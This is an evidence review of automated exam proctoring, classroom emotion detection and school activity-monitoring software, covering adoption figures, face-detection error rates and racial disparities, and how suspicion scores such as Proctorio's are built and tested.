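# Automated proctoring and emotion inference used on students: the evidence

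## Three kinds of software that watch students

Schools and universities use three kinds of software to monitor students. Automated proctoring watches students taking exams at home and flags moments that might be cheating. Emotion and engagement detection estimates from video how a student feels or how closely they are paying attention. Student activity monitoring scans what students write and search for on school accounts, mostly for signs that they might hurt themselves or someone else. The products come from different companies and serve different purposes, but they work in much the same way, sorting through far more material than any teacher could and passing a small part of it to a person.

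### Exam proctoring

Students under automated proctoring usually start by holding an identity card up to the webcam. Many then have to do a room scan, turning the camera around the room to show that nobody else is there, and a locked-down browser keeps them from opening anything except the exam. While they work, the software records video, sound, the screen and often the keyboard and mouse.

*Re-Examining the Examiners* (Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Chrome Web Store review by a test-taker who was thrown out partway through an exam when the proctoring program lost their face, "claiming face not visible". They had to restart, show their face and ID card again and try to reload the exam where they had left off. Sometimes the browser crashed during this process and they had to start over.

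Remote proctoring, the supervision of an exam through the student's own camera, microphone and computer, dates from the early 2000s. In its older form, a person watches the video feed. In automated proctoring, software flags events such as a switch between windows, a second voice or a face that leaves the frame. Heinrich (2025), in *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems*, compared the public descriptions of 33 systems, all of them commercial services, and found no complete open-source alternative. This report is mainly concerned with universities, but licensing bodies and employers also buy proctoring, for professional certificates and driving tests.

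The campus closures of 2020 turned remote proctoring from a niche product into a common one. In an April 2020 poll by EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, about half of 312 respondents reported using it. That November, Royce Kimmons and George Veletsianos searched the websites of 2,155 colleges and universities in the United States and Canada for the names of the five leading services. They reported in EDUCAUSE Review's *Proctoring Software in Higher Ed* that 62.9% of the sites mentioned at least one (65.8% in the United States and 39.2% in Canada). Respondus appeared on 52.4% of sites, followed by ProctorU (25.7%), Proctorio (19.6%), Examity (18.0%) and Honorlock (7.7%).

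These figures probably overstate how many institutions used software that monitors faces. A mention could come from a single department, and Respondus also sells a lockdown browser that doesn't use a camera. The University of Victoria, for example, supported that browser but refused to approve the company's webcam product.

The count is now six years old, and later evidence is patchier. Hutchinson and colleagues found about 1,170 user reviews of proctoring browser extensions from the years through 2020, and about 2,410 from 2021 to 2024. Reviews are a crude sign of use, but these suggest that proctoring continued after the closures ended. Universities are still buying it. Ohio University's *Updates to online proctoring* (2026) announced a switch from Proctortrack to Proctorio from July 1, 2026, after competitive bidding. Heinrich's own university, Massey in New Zealand, instead suspended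 online proctoring for a year to evaluate it.

British universities kept remote exams, mostly without proctoring. According to Times Higher Education's *Most universities still use online exams despite cheating fears*, 93 of the 119 universities that answered freedom-of-information requests from Philip Newton and Michael Draper of Swansea University still ran online exams nearly four years after the last lockdown rules ended. Sixty of them, or 74% of those that answered the question about proctoring, used no proctoring service. In August 2026 the think tank Policy Exchange called on universities to end unsupervised remote exams immediately, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026). A university that takes the advice could bring students back into exam halls or buy proctoring.

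### Emotion and engagement detection

In May 2018, Chinese newspapers reported that cameras in a classroom at Hangzhou No. 11 High School scanned the pupils every thirty seconds. Software from the camera manufacturer Hikvision sorted their faces into categories such as happy, sad, angry and scared, and their behaviour into categories such as reading, writing and lying across the desk. When a pupil seemed inattentive for long enough, the teacher received a notice.

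Systems like this one combine two tasks. Emotion inference means deriving a person's feelings or mental state from their face, voice, body or words. Engagement detection is narrower and means estimating from video how attentive or involved a student is. Exam proctoring uses many of the same measurements. Heinrich lists proctoring products that analyse gaze direction or track lip and eye movements. But vendors interpret the measurements differently. A long look away from the screen counts towards suspicion of cheating in one product and towards boredom in another.

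Other companies besides Hikvision have worked on software that infers students' emotions. Find Solution AI, a Hong Kong firm, sells a learning program called 4 Little Trees that reads pupils' expressions through the webcam as they work, and schools there used it during the pandemic. In 2022 Intel and Classroom Technologies, a company that builds teaching software on top of Zoom, were developing a tool to tell teachers which students on a video call looked bored or confused. It is hard to say how many classrooms use such software. Nobody seems to have counted them, as others have for proctoring and activity monitoring, and the best-known cases are pilots or come from the vendors.

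### Student activity monitoring

A sophomore at the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics in Washington state wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene. Her district uses Gaggle's software to scan what pupils write and search for, and the story set off an alert. The school called her into the principal's office. "I'm glad they're being safe about it," she told Bryan and Lurye (*‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, 2025), though she also found it "a bit much".

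Gaggle's software monitors school-issued laptops and tablets around the clock, as well as a pupil's own device whenever the pupil logs into a school account on it. School districts buy the software, and the market grew rapidly when the pandemic led schools to issue devices to nearly every American child. Bryan and Lurye report that Gaggle covers roughly 1,500 districts and 6 million students. They also cite a US Senate investigation that found more than 7,000 schools or districts using products from a rival, GoGuardian, in 2021. *The free school laptop comes home with a spy inside* (Komando, 2026) gives a more recent figure of about 27 million students for GoGuardian, but it is a consumer-advice column, so the figure deserves some caution.

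In a survey for *Hand in hand*, a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school monitored student activity in the 2024–25 school year. Only 50% of parents said so, and another 25% were not sure. The group surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 and 1,018 parents between June and August 2025, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. The teachers' figure has stayed at 88 or 89% since 2021–22, so the market looks close to saturated.

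The survey's broad definition, however, covers both software that lets a teacher see pupils' screens during a lesson and software that searches their messages for talk of suicide, so fewer than 89% of schools may be searching messages.

### Whom the evidence is about

Most research on proctoring concerns adults, largely university students. Hutchinson and colleagues also surveyed people who had taken professional and other tests, and everyone in their sample who gave an age was 18 or over. Activity monitoring software is made for schools, and the evidence on it concerns minors and their teachers and parents. In work on emotion and engagement detection, some researchers film university volunteers and others film children in class.

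The age gap matters because findings about adults may not apply to children. Younger children fidget and look around more, which could change what a camera-based system flags. They also have less choice about being monitored. An adult can sometimes choose a course with a different kind of exam, while a twelve-year-old has to go to school and generally has to use a school-issued laptop.

### From camera to consequence

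All three kinds of software follow the same steps. The software captures something, measures it and turns the measurement into a score or label. In proctoring this is often a suspicion score, a number or rank that sums up a student's flags and measured behaviour. Certain scores or labels produce a flag, which marks a student, a moment or a message for a person to look at. In human review, a person checks the flagged material before anyone acts on it. The last step is a consequence for the student. Some proctoring products change the order slightly by raising flags first and adding them up afterwards.

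| Link | Exam proctoring | Emotion and engagement detection | Student activity monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Webcam, microphone, screen, keyboard | Classroom camera or webcam | Messages, documents, searches, images |
| Measurement | Face in view, gaze, voices, window switches | Facial movement, gaze, posture | Words, phrases, image content |
| Score or label | Suspicion score | "Bored", "confused", an attention level | "Self-harm", "violence", "bullying" |
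| Flag | Marked moment in the recording | Notice to the teacher | Alert with a screenshot |
| Human review | Proctor or instructor watches the clip | The teacher, if anyone | Company reviewer, school staff or both |
| Consequence | Nothing, an interrupted exam, a misconduct case | A reminder, a change to the lesson | A talk with a counsellor, a call home, police |

Errors can occur at each step. At capture, the lighting may be too dim, or a younger brother may borrow his sister's laptop and have his searches recorded under her name. The Chrome reviewer's problem occurred at measurement. They said the program failed to find a face while they were sitting in front of the camera.

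A label can be wrong even when the measurement behind it is correct. Software may correctly record that a student looked away from the screen for eight seconds, but whether that amounts to suspicious behaviour or boredom is a matter of interpretation, which a sharper camera can't settle. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures the thing it is named after.

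Someone has to choose the threshold at which the software flags a student. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent students.

Human review is meant to catch earlier mistakes, but reviewers see only what the software flags. A careful reviewer can throw out a false flag, but can't catch cheating or a desperate message that the software missed. Some products weaken this step or leave it out. Heinrich identified three proctoring systems with some form of automated decision-making, one of which advertises that customers can "eliminate manual reviews", and found that most vendors do not make clear how much their software does on its own. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) analysed the websites of 14 school monitoring companies and found that six reported having a human review team, while at the others any checking falls to the school.

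Even when the software finds the kind of text it was built to find, the response by schools and police can harm the student. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had been teasing her about her complexion and calling her Mexican. She answered in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle's software flagged it. Officers arrested her that morning, and her mother says the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A state law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

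### Four numbers for judging a flag

Four measures describe how well any system of this kind sorts people, and vendors' claims of "accuracy" tend to blur them together.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the system flags. If 100 students cheat and the software flags 70 of them, its sensitivity is 70%.
- **Specificity** is the share of innocent cases that the system leaves unflagged. If 1,000 students do nothing wrong and the software flags 50 of them anyway, its specificity is 95%.
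- **Base rate** is how common the real cases are among everyone watched. It describes the students and has nothing to do with the software.
- **Positive predictive value**, or PPV, is the share of flags that point to a real case. For a student with a flag against their name, this is the number that counts.

The first three determine the fourth:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

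The numerator is the share of everyone watched who are real cases and are flagged. The denominator is the share who are flagged at all, including innocent people.

Suppose a machine at a packing plant checks eggs for cracks. It flags 90% of cracked eggs and passes 95% of sound ones, and 1% of the eggs are cracked. Out of 10,000 eggs, 100 are cracked, and the machine flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound eggs, which is 495. Of the 585 flagged eggs, 90 are cracked, so the PPV is about 15%. If 20% of the eggs were cracked, the same machine, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a PPV of about 82%.

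So when the thing a system looks for is rare, the system can do well on both measures and still be wrong about most of what it flags. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this. On the ordinary day at the plant, a machine that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of the eggs.

Some of the four numbers are also harder to measure than others. A school that investigates every alert and records the results can calculate PPV, provided its staff can recognize a real case. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because it requires knowing which cases the software missed, and students who cheat undetected usually don't report it. One way to measure it is to stage an exam and tell some of the volunteers to cheat.

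## Checking that the right face is in front of the camera

Before proctoring software can judge anything a student does, it has to find the student's face (face detection). Some products also check whether the face belongs to the right person (face verification). People tend to call both "facial recognition", but they fail for different reasons, and either can fail even when the student is looking straight at the camera.

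### How the software checks a face

Verification compares two pictures, typically the photo on an ID card and a new one from the webcam. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual sequence. NIST is the US agency that runs one of the most extensive public testing programmes for face software.

1. The software finds the face in each picture and lines it up.
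2. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, known as a template. Two photos of the same person should produce similar lists.
3. The software compares the two lists and computes a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the faces as the same person. Whoever runs the system sets the threshold.

Some proctoring products stop after the first step and only check that the picture contains a face.

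What a student notices depends on how the product uses the result. Examplify, a program for taking law and bar exams, doesn't let a student start if their face doesn't match. Areeb Khan, a law student in New York, tried to sign in for a practice bar exam in 2020 and got the message "Due to poor lighting we are unable to identify your face." He added lights, then tried from his bathroom, the brightest room in the apartment. He got in after days of back and forth with customer service, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*. Khan suspected that his dark skin was the problem. ExamSoft, which makes Examplify, said its process was "non-biased". The message didn't make clear whether the software had failed to find a face or had found one and rejected it.

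Face checks can also fail during the exam. If the institution turns the feature on, Examplify takes pictures at intervals and compares them with the first one, and a mismatch sends the exam to human review. Respondus Monitor, a rival product, adds a "missing from frame" flag when it stops detecting the student's face. Instructors can also let it show on-screen alerts, which students have to respond to while answering questions. Similar problems led Robin Pocornie, a student in Amsterdam, to bring a discrimination complaint.

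### Two ways to get a match wrong

Verification can reject the right person or accept the wrong one. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that the system wrongly rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that it wrongly accepts. For a threshold T:

FNMR(T) = genuine pairs that score below T / all genuine pairs

FMR(T) = impostor pairs that score T or higher / all impostor pairs

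Raising the threshold T increases the share of genuine pairs rejected (the FNMR), or at best leaves it unchanged, and reduces the share of impostor pairs accepted (the FMR). Lowering T does the opposite. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, measured this trade-off for FaceLLM-8B, an AI model specially trained on faces. At a threshold that accepted 10% of impostor pairs, the model rejected 2% of genuine pairs. At a stricter threshold, both error rates were 5.13%.

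A better algorithm can reduce both errors at once, because it separates the scores of genuine and impostor pairs more widely. Adjusting the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. In an exam, a false match lets a hired stand-in take the test, while a false non-match harms an honest student by keeping them out or flagging their exam.

Repeated checks make the second problem worse. Suppose the FNMR is 1% and the software checks each student twenty times during an exam. If the errors were independent, about 18% of honest students would fail at least one check. They probably aren't independent, because a student with a dim lamp or an old ID photo is likely to fail repeatedly. That means fewer students would fail a check, but those who did would tend to fail more of them.

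### The model inside Examplify

Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, reverse-engineered four programs that American law schools and bar examiners use for exams. Examplify was the most common, used by 99 of the 180 law schools they surveyed. They found that its face check ran on face-api.js, a free software library with ready-made models that anyone can download, so they could test the models without help from ExamSoft, Examplify's maker.

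The researchers used four collections of photographs. MORPH-II comes from government records and Multi-PIE from a research study, and both were taken under fairly controlled conditions. LFWA+ and VGGFace2 contain everyday pictures with varied lighting and poses. For each person, the researchers took the earliest picture as the reference, much as a school would use an ID photo, and compared later pictures with it.

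The models wrongly rejected 0.66% of genuine pairs on MORPH-II, 9.2% on Multi-PIE, 22% on LFWA+ and 14% on VGGFace2. Burgess and colleagues report an average FNMR of 11.47%, which people have since cited repeatedly about Examplify. This is the unweighted mean of four very different results, so it depends heavily on which datasets they included. It also doesn't measure the share of students Examplify locked out, because none of the photographs came from an exam and a student who fails can try again, as Khan did.

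The false match rates showed the opposite pattern, with the models accepting 21% of impostors on MORPH-II and 19% on Multi-PIE, but well under 1% on the two everyday collections. The low rejection rate on MORPH-II therefore came with very weak security. The four other face systems compared had similar problems. VGG-Face, for example, rejected only 2 to 4% of genuine pairs but accepted 42 to 83% of impostors, depending on the collection.

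Because impostors are presumably rare, even the results with a low FMR look bad for honest students. At the VGGFace2 rates, the software would reject 14% of honest students and accept 0.42% of stand-ins. If one exam-taker in a hundred were a stand-in, then out of 10,000 people it would reject nearly all of the 100 stand-ins and 1,386 of the 9,900 honest students, so about 14 of every 15 rejections would be mistakes.

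The results by race are mixed. These are the false non-match rates for the models in Examplify:

| Photographs | Black | White | Asian | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% (Hispanic) |
| LFWA+ | 23% | 22% | 18% | 21% (Indian) |
| VGGFace2 | 20% | 13% | 14% | 11% (Indian) |

Black people had a clear disadvantage on VGGFace2, almost none on LFWA+, and a slight advantage on MORPH-II. Burgess and colleagues conclude that the software may disadvantage some minority students "in certain cases", which seems about right. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how much worse the software performs for Black students. The labels also record race, though the researchers acknowledge that skin tone is more closely tied to how these systems perform.

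The repeated checks during an exam were tested on Multi-PIE pictures with different head positions, expressions and lighting. Expression hardly affected the results. The Examplify models performed well with heads turned up to 60 degrees, and better than the alternatives, but errors rose sharply as the lighting became less like that of the reference picture. This can easily happen when a student starts an exam in daylight and finishes after dark.

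Burgess and colleagues also found that students could get round the anti-cheating measures in all four programs, in some cases without much technical skill. That weakens the case for tolerating false rejections for the sake of security. They recommend avoiding face recognition in exams, and giving human reviewers a central role wherever an institution insists on using it.

### Flags and skin tone at the University of Louisville

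Burgess and colleagues tested a component on photographs, while *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined how a finished product affected actual students. Yoder-Himes and colleagues collected the instructor reports that Respondus Monitor produced for 357 students at the University of Louisville, from one exam in each of four large science courses in autumn 2020. They sorted the students by skin tone, using the photo each student took at the start of the exam.

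| Average per student | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 41 | 187 | 129 |
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Students with darker skin got about five times as many flags as students with lighter skin. "Missing from frame" flags account for roughly four-fifths of that gap, which suggests that face detection is the main cause. The product also ranks students by how much their recordings need review, and darker-skinned students were more likely to be placed in the medium or high categories. This puts them near the top of the instructor's list before any bias the instructor may have can affect the review.

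Darker-skinned women fared worst and were 5.6 times as likely as lighter-skinned women to be flagged. In most comparisons, darker-skinned men did not differ reliably from other groups, but I'd read little into that contrast between darker-skinned women and men.

The darker-skinned group contained only 24 women and 17 men. The software detected a face 78% of the time for the women and 81% of the time for the men. With only 17 men, a statistical test could easily miss a real difference.

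Yoder-Himes and colleagues checked whether differences in behavior or equipment could explain the results by watching the recordings of the 298 students whose videos were still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, none of them Black, and eight of those 12 had the lowest priority for review. They found no differences between groups in cheating, noise, or leaving or partly leaving the picture. Internet interruptions were slightly more common among darker-skinned students, but reductions in video quality were not, and both were rare.

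Lighting is harder to rule out as an explanation. Students with darker and medium skin more often had the light behind or beside them (p = 0.03), which makes a face harder to detect. The researchers doubt that this explains so large a gap, since the position of the light did not predict flags among students as a whole. Poor lighting could still matter more for dark skin than for light skin, but then the software would be treating students unequally under the same conditions.

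The video check is also limited because the researchers recorded whether a student left the picture, not how many times, so they couldn't compare the recordings directly with the number of "missing from frame" flags. Their skin-tone categories are rough too. A second person classified 40 of the photos and agreed exactly with the first on only 47% of them, though the two were within one step of each other on 97.5%, so the researchers merged the six categories into three. The result rests on 41 darker-skinned students, one university and one version of one product. It is good evidence that Respondus Monitor worked worse for darker-skinned students in autumn 2020, but the size of the gap is less certain.

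### The detection models in Proctorio

Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher whose school used Proctorio, examined the code of Proctorio's browser extension in 2021. The names of its face-detection files matched those of models from OpenCV, a free image-processing library. According to Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, she showed that Proctorio's face detection and OpenCV's models performed identically on the same set of faces, and a security researcher repeated her analysis.

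Satheesan then ran the OpenCV models on images containing nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a dataset labelled by race. The models failed to detect a face in 57% of the images labelled as Black, 41% of the Middle Eastern ones and 40% of the white ones. The failure rates for East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian, and Latino faces were between 33% and 37%.

Proctorio first told Motherboard that the public reports "don't accurately capture how our technology works in full", and did not say whether it had adjusted the models. In a later post, *Setting the Record Straight*, the company objected to the photographs because FairFace includes cartoons, children, altered backgrounds and people hiding their faces, and none of the pictures came from a webcam. Proctorio added that its outside auditors had "found no measurable bias". It offers their reports to current and prospective customers.

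The company has a point about the absolute numbers. If its software really missed 40% of white faces during exams, hardly anyone could use it. FairFace is also poorly suited to this purpose because its pictures are tightly cropped around a single face and don't mark where the face is. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) rules it out for assessing face detectors for that reason.

However, difficult pictures would explain the gap between 57% and 40% only if they were more common among the Black faces, and Proctorio's post gives no evidence that they were. A test on webcam footage, with public results by skin tone, would settle the question much better than either side's argument.

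### Where the technology stands now

Verification has improved a lot since these studies. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. Grother also searched for his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people, and ten algorithms could find it from a picture with his head turned 90 degrees. The best software may now have little trouble with the sideways faces that most systems failed on in the study by Burgess and colleagues.

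Error rates still differ between groups, and the differences are larger for false matches than for false non-matches. In 2019, NIST reported that false match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often varied by less than a factor of 3. Grother shows that, for a recent algorithm, the false match rate among men aged 20 to 35 still ranges from about 1 in 24,000 for eastern Europeans to about 1 in 1,600 for the worst-affected regions. These rates are far lower than those of the models in Examplify. In an exam, the difference would mainly make it easier for a stand-in from the same part of the world as the student to pass the face check, and wouldn't by itself lock anyone out.

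False non-matches, the error that locks students out, depend strongly on photo quality. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives two causes of group differences in this error: underexposed photos of people with dark skin, and cameras at the wrong angle for very tall or short people. Group differences in false matches can occur even with excellent photos, for instance when the training data contained too few people from a group.

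*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* offers a recent illustration of how much the picture matters.

In this 2026 paper, every system tested showed negligible differences between groups on passport photos. On security camera stills and video, the false match rates for South and Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces were two to three times the average. Women had 1.4 times the rate of men, and people aged 60 to 74 had twice the average. Home webcam images probably fall between passport photos and security camera footage, and are closer to the footage when the room is dark.

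The closest recent evidence on exam ID checks comes from outside education. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) had 3,991 adults photograph their identity cards and themselves on their own phones, then ran the pictures through five commercial products. Four wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of people, and the fifth wrongly rejected 53.1%.

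Those figures cover the whole process, including image capture, the document check and the test that a live person is present, so the face match may account for only some of the failures. They are probably also too low, because they leave out people who gave up partway through. The effect on a student is much the same whichever step fails. A system can evidently reject one person in ten at home even when its algorithm has excellent scores in a laboratory test. Three of the five products used algorithms that NIST had tested.

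One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than average. No product showed a reliable difference by sex or age. Three more products came close to the limit Fatima and colleagues set for calling results inequitable. The study had only 576 people in the darkest skin-tone group.

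Face detection still seems to work less well on darker skin. Moussi and colleagues labelled the faces in 16,256 pictures of crowds, parades, sport and other events, and trained a detector called YOLOv5 on them. They removed the blurriest and most obscured faces and gave each ethnic group test pictures of similar difficulty, which addresses part of Proctorio's objection to the FairFace test. Models whose training data included Black faces detected about 86% of the Black faces in the test pictures, compared with 89 to 92% of the Asian, Indian and white faces. When the researchers removed Black faces from the training data, the detection rate for Black faces fell to 83.5%.

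The gap is much smaller than Satheesan's, but the tests are too different to compare directly. About 71% of the images in this collection show white people, one person assigned all the labels by eye, and the pictures don't resemble photos of a student at a desk.

Detectors also differ widely in how many faces they find. *FairDeFace* (2025) compares five of them, and one, MTCNN, found nearly every face in every collection. Two others did well on most collections, but on one called BFW, one of them found 28% of faces and the other found almost none. A detector's settings also affect its results. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, one system failed to find a face in 22% of images with its default minimum face size, and in 3.3% after the researchers lowered it. A setting like this could cause a detector to miss a student who sits well back from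 the laptop, whatever their skin tone.

Whether face software works worse for women seems to depend on the task. At Louisville, the software detected men's faces for slightly less of the exam than women's, and Moussi and colleagues also found men slightly harder to detect. Earlier studies disagree about which sex is harder to detect. In verification, women still tend to have more false matches.

Vendors might also replace dedicated face software with general-purpose AI models that compare two pictures. Öztürk and colleagues tried this with small, freely available models. The best general-purpose model had an equal error rate of 8.54% on the easier of two tests, well behind dedicated systems. White faces had the highest error rate in five of the eight usable models. Much larger models now exist, so the accuracy figures may soon be out of date. The unfamiliar pattern of errors is more useful,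 because it means a university would learn little about the new software from an audit of the old.

The specific numbers for Examplify, Respondus Monitor and Proctorio are therefore probably out of date if the companies have updated their software, but it is far from certain that they have. None of the newer studies tested a proctoring product, and Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk in its own right. A university can't infer from NIST's best results that its own vendor uses a comparable algorithm.

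### Children's faces

There is even less evidence for schools. Grother lists children among the remaining sources of error in face recognition, along with very poor images, ageing over long periods and injury. His figures for teenagers come from searching for one person among 1.6 million, which is harder than verification. One algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when the first photo was taken in their early teens and the second ten years later. Recognition worked best for people between 30 and 60.

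A school would normally have a photo only a year or two old, so the school's error rate should be much lower than that. But children's faces change quickly, and a pupil's photo may become unusable before the end of secondary school, even though an adult's could be used for a decade.

False matches are also a concern. Apple warns, in a passage that Grother reproduces, that Face ID is more likely to make them between siblings who look alike and among children under 13, whose distinct features may not have fully developed. An older sibling is also among the people more likely to take a test for a child at home.

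None of the proctoring studies followed pupils, so they don't show how often any of this happens. Proctorio rejected the FairFace test partly because it includes children, saying that "children and cartoons don't take tests". A school considering such a product should ask whether the vendor's audits included any children.

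## How behaviour is scored as suspicious and then reviewed

After the face check, proctoring software measures what the student does for the rest of the exam, and many products turn these measurements into a suspicion score. Proctorio's score is one of the better documented, because researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tried the product on 30 students and published the settings they used and every student's result.

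### How Proctorio builds its score

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) lists eight "frame metrics" used to calculate the score: navigating away from the exam, keystrokes, copying and pasting, resizing the browser, sound level, head and eye movement, extra faces in view, and leaving the room. Each metric has a weight, which the teacher can change. In the default profile at Twente, keystrokes had a weight of 0 and the other seven a weight of 1.

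Proctorio also counts "abnormalities", which are differences between one student and the rest of the class. The teacher can only switch these on or off. The default profile had four on: how long the student took, when they started, when they finished, and signs of collusion. The teacher can turn on others, such as unusual scrolling or clicking. The software looks for statistically significant differences, according to *How to understand the proctoring report*, a guide from MeasureUp, a company that sells certification practice tests.

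The result is a suspicion level from 0 to 100 and a count of abnormalities. By default, a level up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high. Cal State Fullerton tells its staff that the teacher gets a list of the class with the most suspicious students at the top in red and the least suspicious at the bottom in green.

The suspicion level is a weighted tally of things the software detected. The weights come from the settings, not from data on how often students with that level turned out to be cheating. So although many guides show the level as a percentage, a level of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the student cheated.

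The teacher can change the weights even after the exam. Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021) explains that the software calculates every metric for every image, whether or not the setting is on, and recalculates the suspicion level whenever someone changes a weight. On the same recording, one honest student at Twente had a level of 51 (medium suspicion) under the default profile and 69 (high suspicion) under a profile that gave more weight to sound.

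When students are compared with their classmates, a student who mutters while thinking will stand out more in a quiet class than in a noisy one. If many students in a class cheat in the same way, their behaviour becomes part of the average and looks less abnormal.

It isn't clear how many teachers adjust these settings. Temple told its staff that the "Recommended" settings were more than acceptable and advised them not to use custom settings until they understood how they worked. Proctorio says the suspicion level is zero by default, so "no one is flagged unless the administrator adjusts it". That doesn't match the default profile at Twente, so either the product has changed or different customers start with different settings.

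Respondus Monitor's "Review Priority" serves the same purpose. UCA's *Respondus Monitor* guide describes it as showing whether a session "warrants a closer look by the instructor".

### The Twente experiment

Bergmans and colleagues paid 30 computer science students to take a test modelled on a first-year exam they had already sat. They asked six to cheat in ways of their own choosing, and five others to answer honestly but act nervous, to try to provoke false flags. The remaining 19 took the test normally. One of six staff members then reviewed each student's recording. The reviewers didn't know who had which role, but they could see what Proctorio had marked.

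No student reached the high band under the default profile, so the software flagged none of the six cheaters or 24 honest students. The cheaters' levels ranged from 13 to 48, and an honest student had the highest level in the group, 51. The human reviewers caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student.

These results depend on which level is used as the cutoff, and readers can apply other cutoffs to the published levels. Some students had to restart the test, so the table counts each student's highest level.

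| Who counts as flagged | Cheaters (of 6) | Honest students (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Default profile, level 60 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Default profile, level 36 or more | 3 | 6 |
| Profile with more weight on sound, 60 or more | 3 | 3 |
| Profile with more weight on typing, 60 or more | 3 | 3 |
| Human reviewers' verdict | 1 | 1 |

Proctorio's scores contained some information. A teacher who opened every recording in the medium band would have looked at nine students, three of whom were cheating. But opening the recordings would not necessarily have helped. Reviewers were instructed to watch every recording with a level above 30 in full, including those of the three cheaters, and they cleared two of the three.

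The researchers designed the two stricter profiles after the test, to catch as many cheaters as possible without accusing anyone honest. They already knew who had cheated, which a real teacher would not. They also tried to build a separate profile for each of the six cheaters that would place that student in the top 20% of suspicion levels, the part of the class that another Dutch university recommended always reviewing by hand. For three of the six, no combination of settings worked. Proctorio wasn't collecting the data that would have revealed what those students did.

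Six cheaters is a very small sample, though. If the software's true sensitivity were 46%, the chance of missing all six would be 0.54⁶, or about 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity therefore runs from 0 to about 46%. For the 24 honest students, the same calculation gives an interval of 0 to about 14% for the share wrongly flagged. The researchers put the sensitivity "at very close to zero", but six people are too few to establish that. The experiment does make it unlikely that the default settings would catch most cheaters of this kind.

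The finding is also limited to a particular kind of cheater. The cheaters were computer science students who could discuss their plans with each other, and the researchers had asked them to concentrate on technical methods. Ordinary students might be easier to catch. However, the researchers chose technical methods partly because an earlier informal trial had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect low-tech cheating either. The volunteers also had nothing at stake, so they may have looked calmer than real cheaters would.

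Proctorio's spokesperson, David Lux, responded by pointing Motherboard to three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines. It is fair to criticise the Twente study's small sample, as Bergmans and colleagues do themselves. But as Motherboard noted, none of the three other studies was a controlled experiment. They used surveys or statistical models to estimate how much students cheat and what they think of proctoring. Proctoring can discourage cheating without detecting it, so these studies don't answer the question the Twente researchers asked.

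### Larger and newer tests

In *The Accuracy of AI-Based Automatic Proctoring in Online Exams*, Tweissi, Al Etaiwi and Al Eisawi (2022) ran automated proctoring on 244 exam attempts in 14 courses at a Middle Eastern university, then had five human proctors check the output. The software looked for screen violations, speech, unfamiliar faces, extra faces and eye movements. Its decision was wrong in 74 attempts (about 30%), and on average it flagged more violations than the humans did (35.6% against 26.0%).

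"Wrong" here means the software disagreed with the human proctors. Nobody knew which students had cheated, so a cheater missed by both would count as a correct decision. The study is better evidence that this software raised too many flags than it is of how many cheaters it caught.

In the Louisville recordings, Respondus Monitor had assigned its lowest review category to most of the students whom the researchers suspected of cheating, which hints that the software misses some cheaters.

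Reported figures for newer research systems are much better. *The three-eyed invigilator* describes a system that detected 90% of cheating when students acted out six scripted scenarios. It processes a frame in 0.02 seconds, fast enough for live use. Cheating is easier to detect in a staged test than in a real exam, because the developers know in advance what kinds to expect. A university would also need the false-flag rate from ordinary exams to judge how likely a flagged student is to have cheated.

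Human proctors detect little cheating, so software wouldn't have to detect much to do better. In *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026), the exam-security company Caveon reports sending undercover test-takers to more than 100 professional certification and licensing exams in the United States. They completed over 90% of their scripted violations undetected, both in test centres and in remote exams. When proctors did notice something, they mostly gave a verbal warning and let the test continue.

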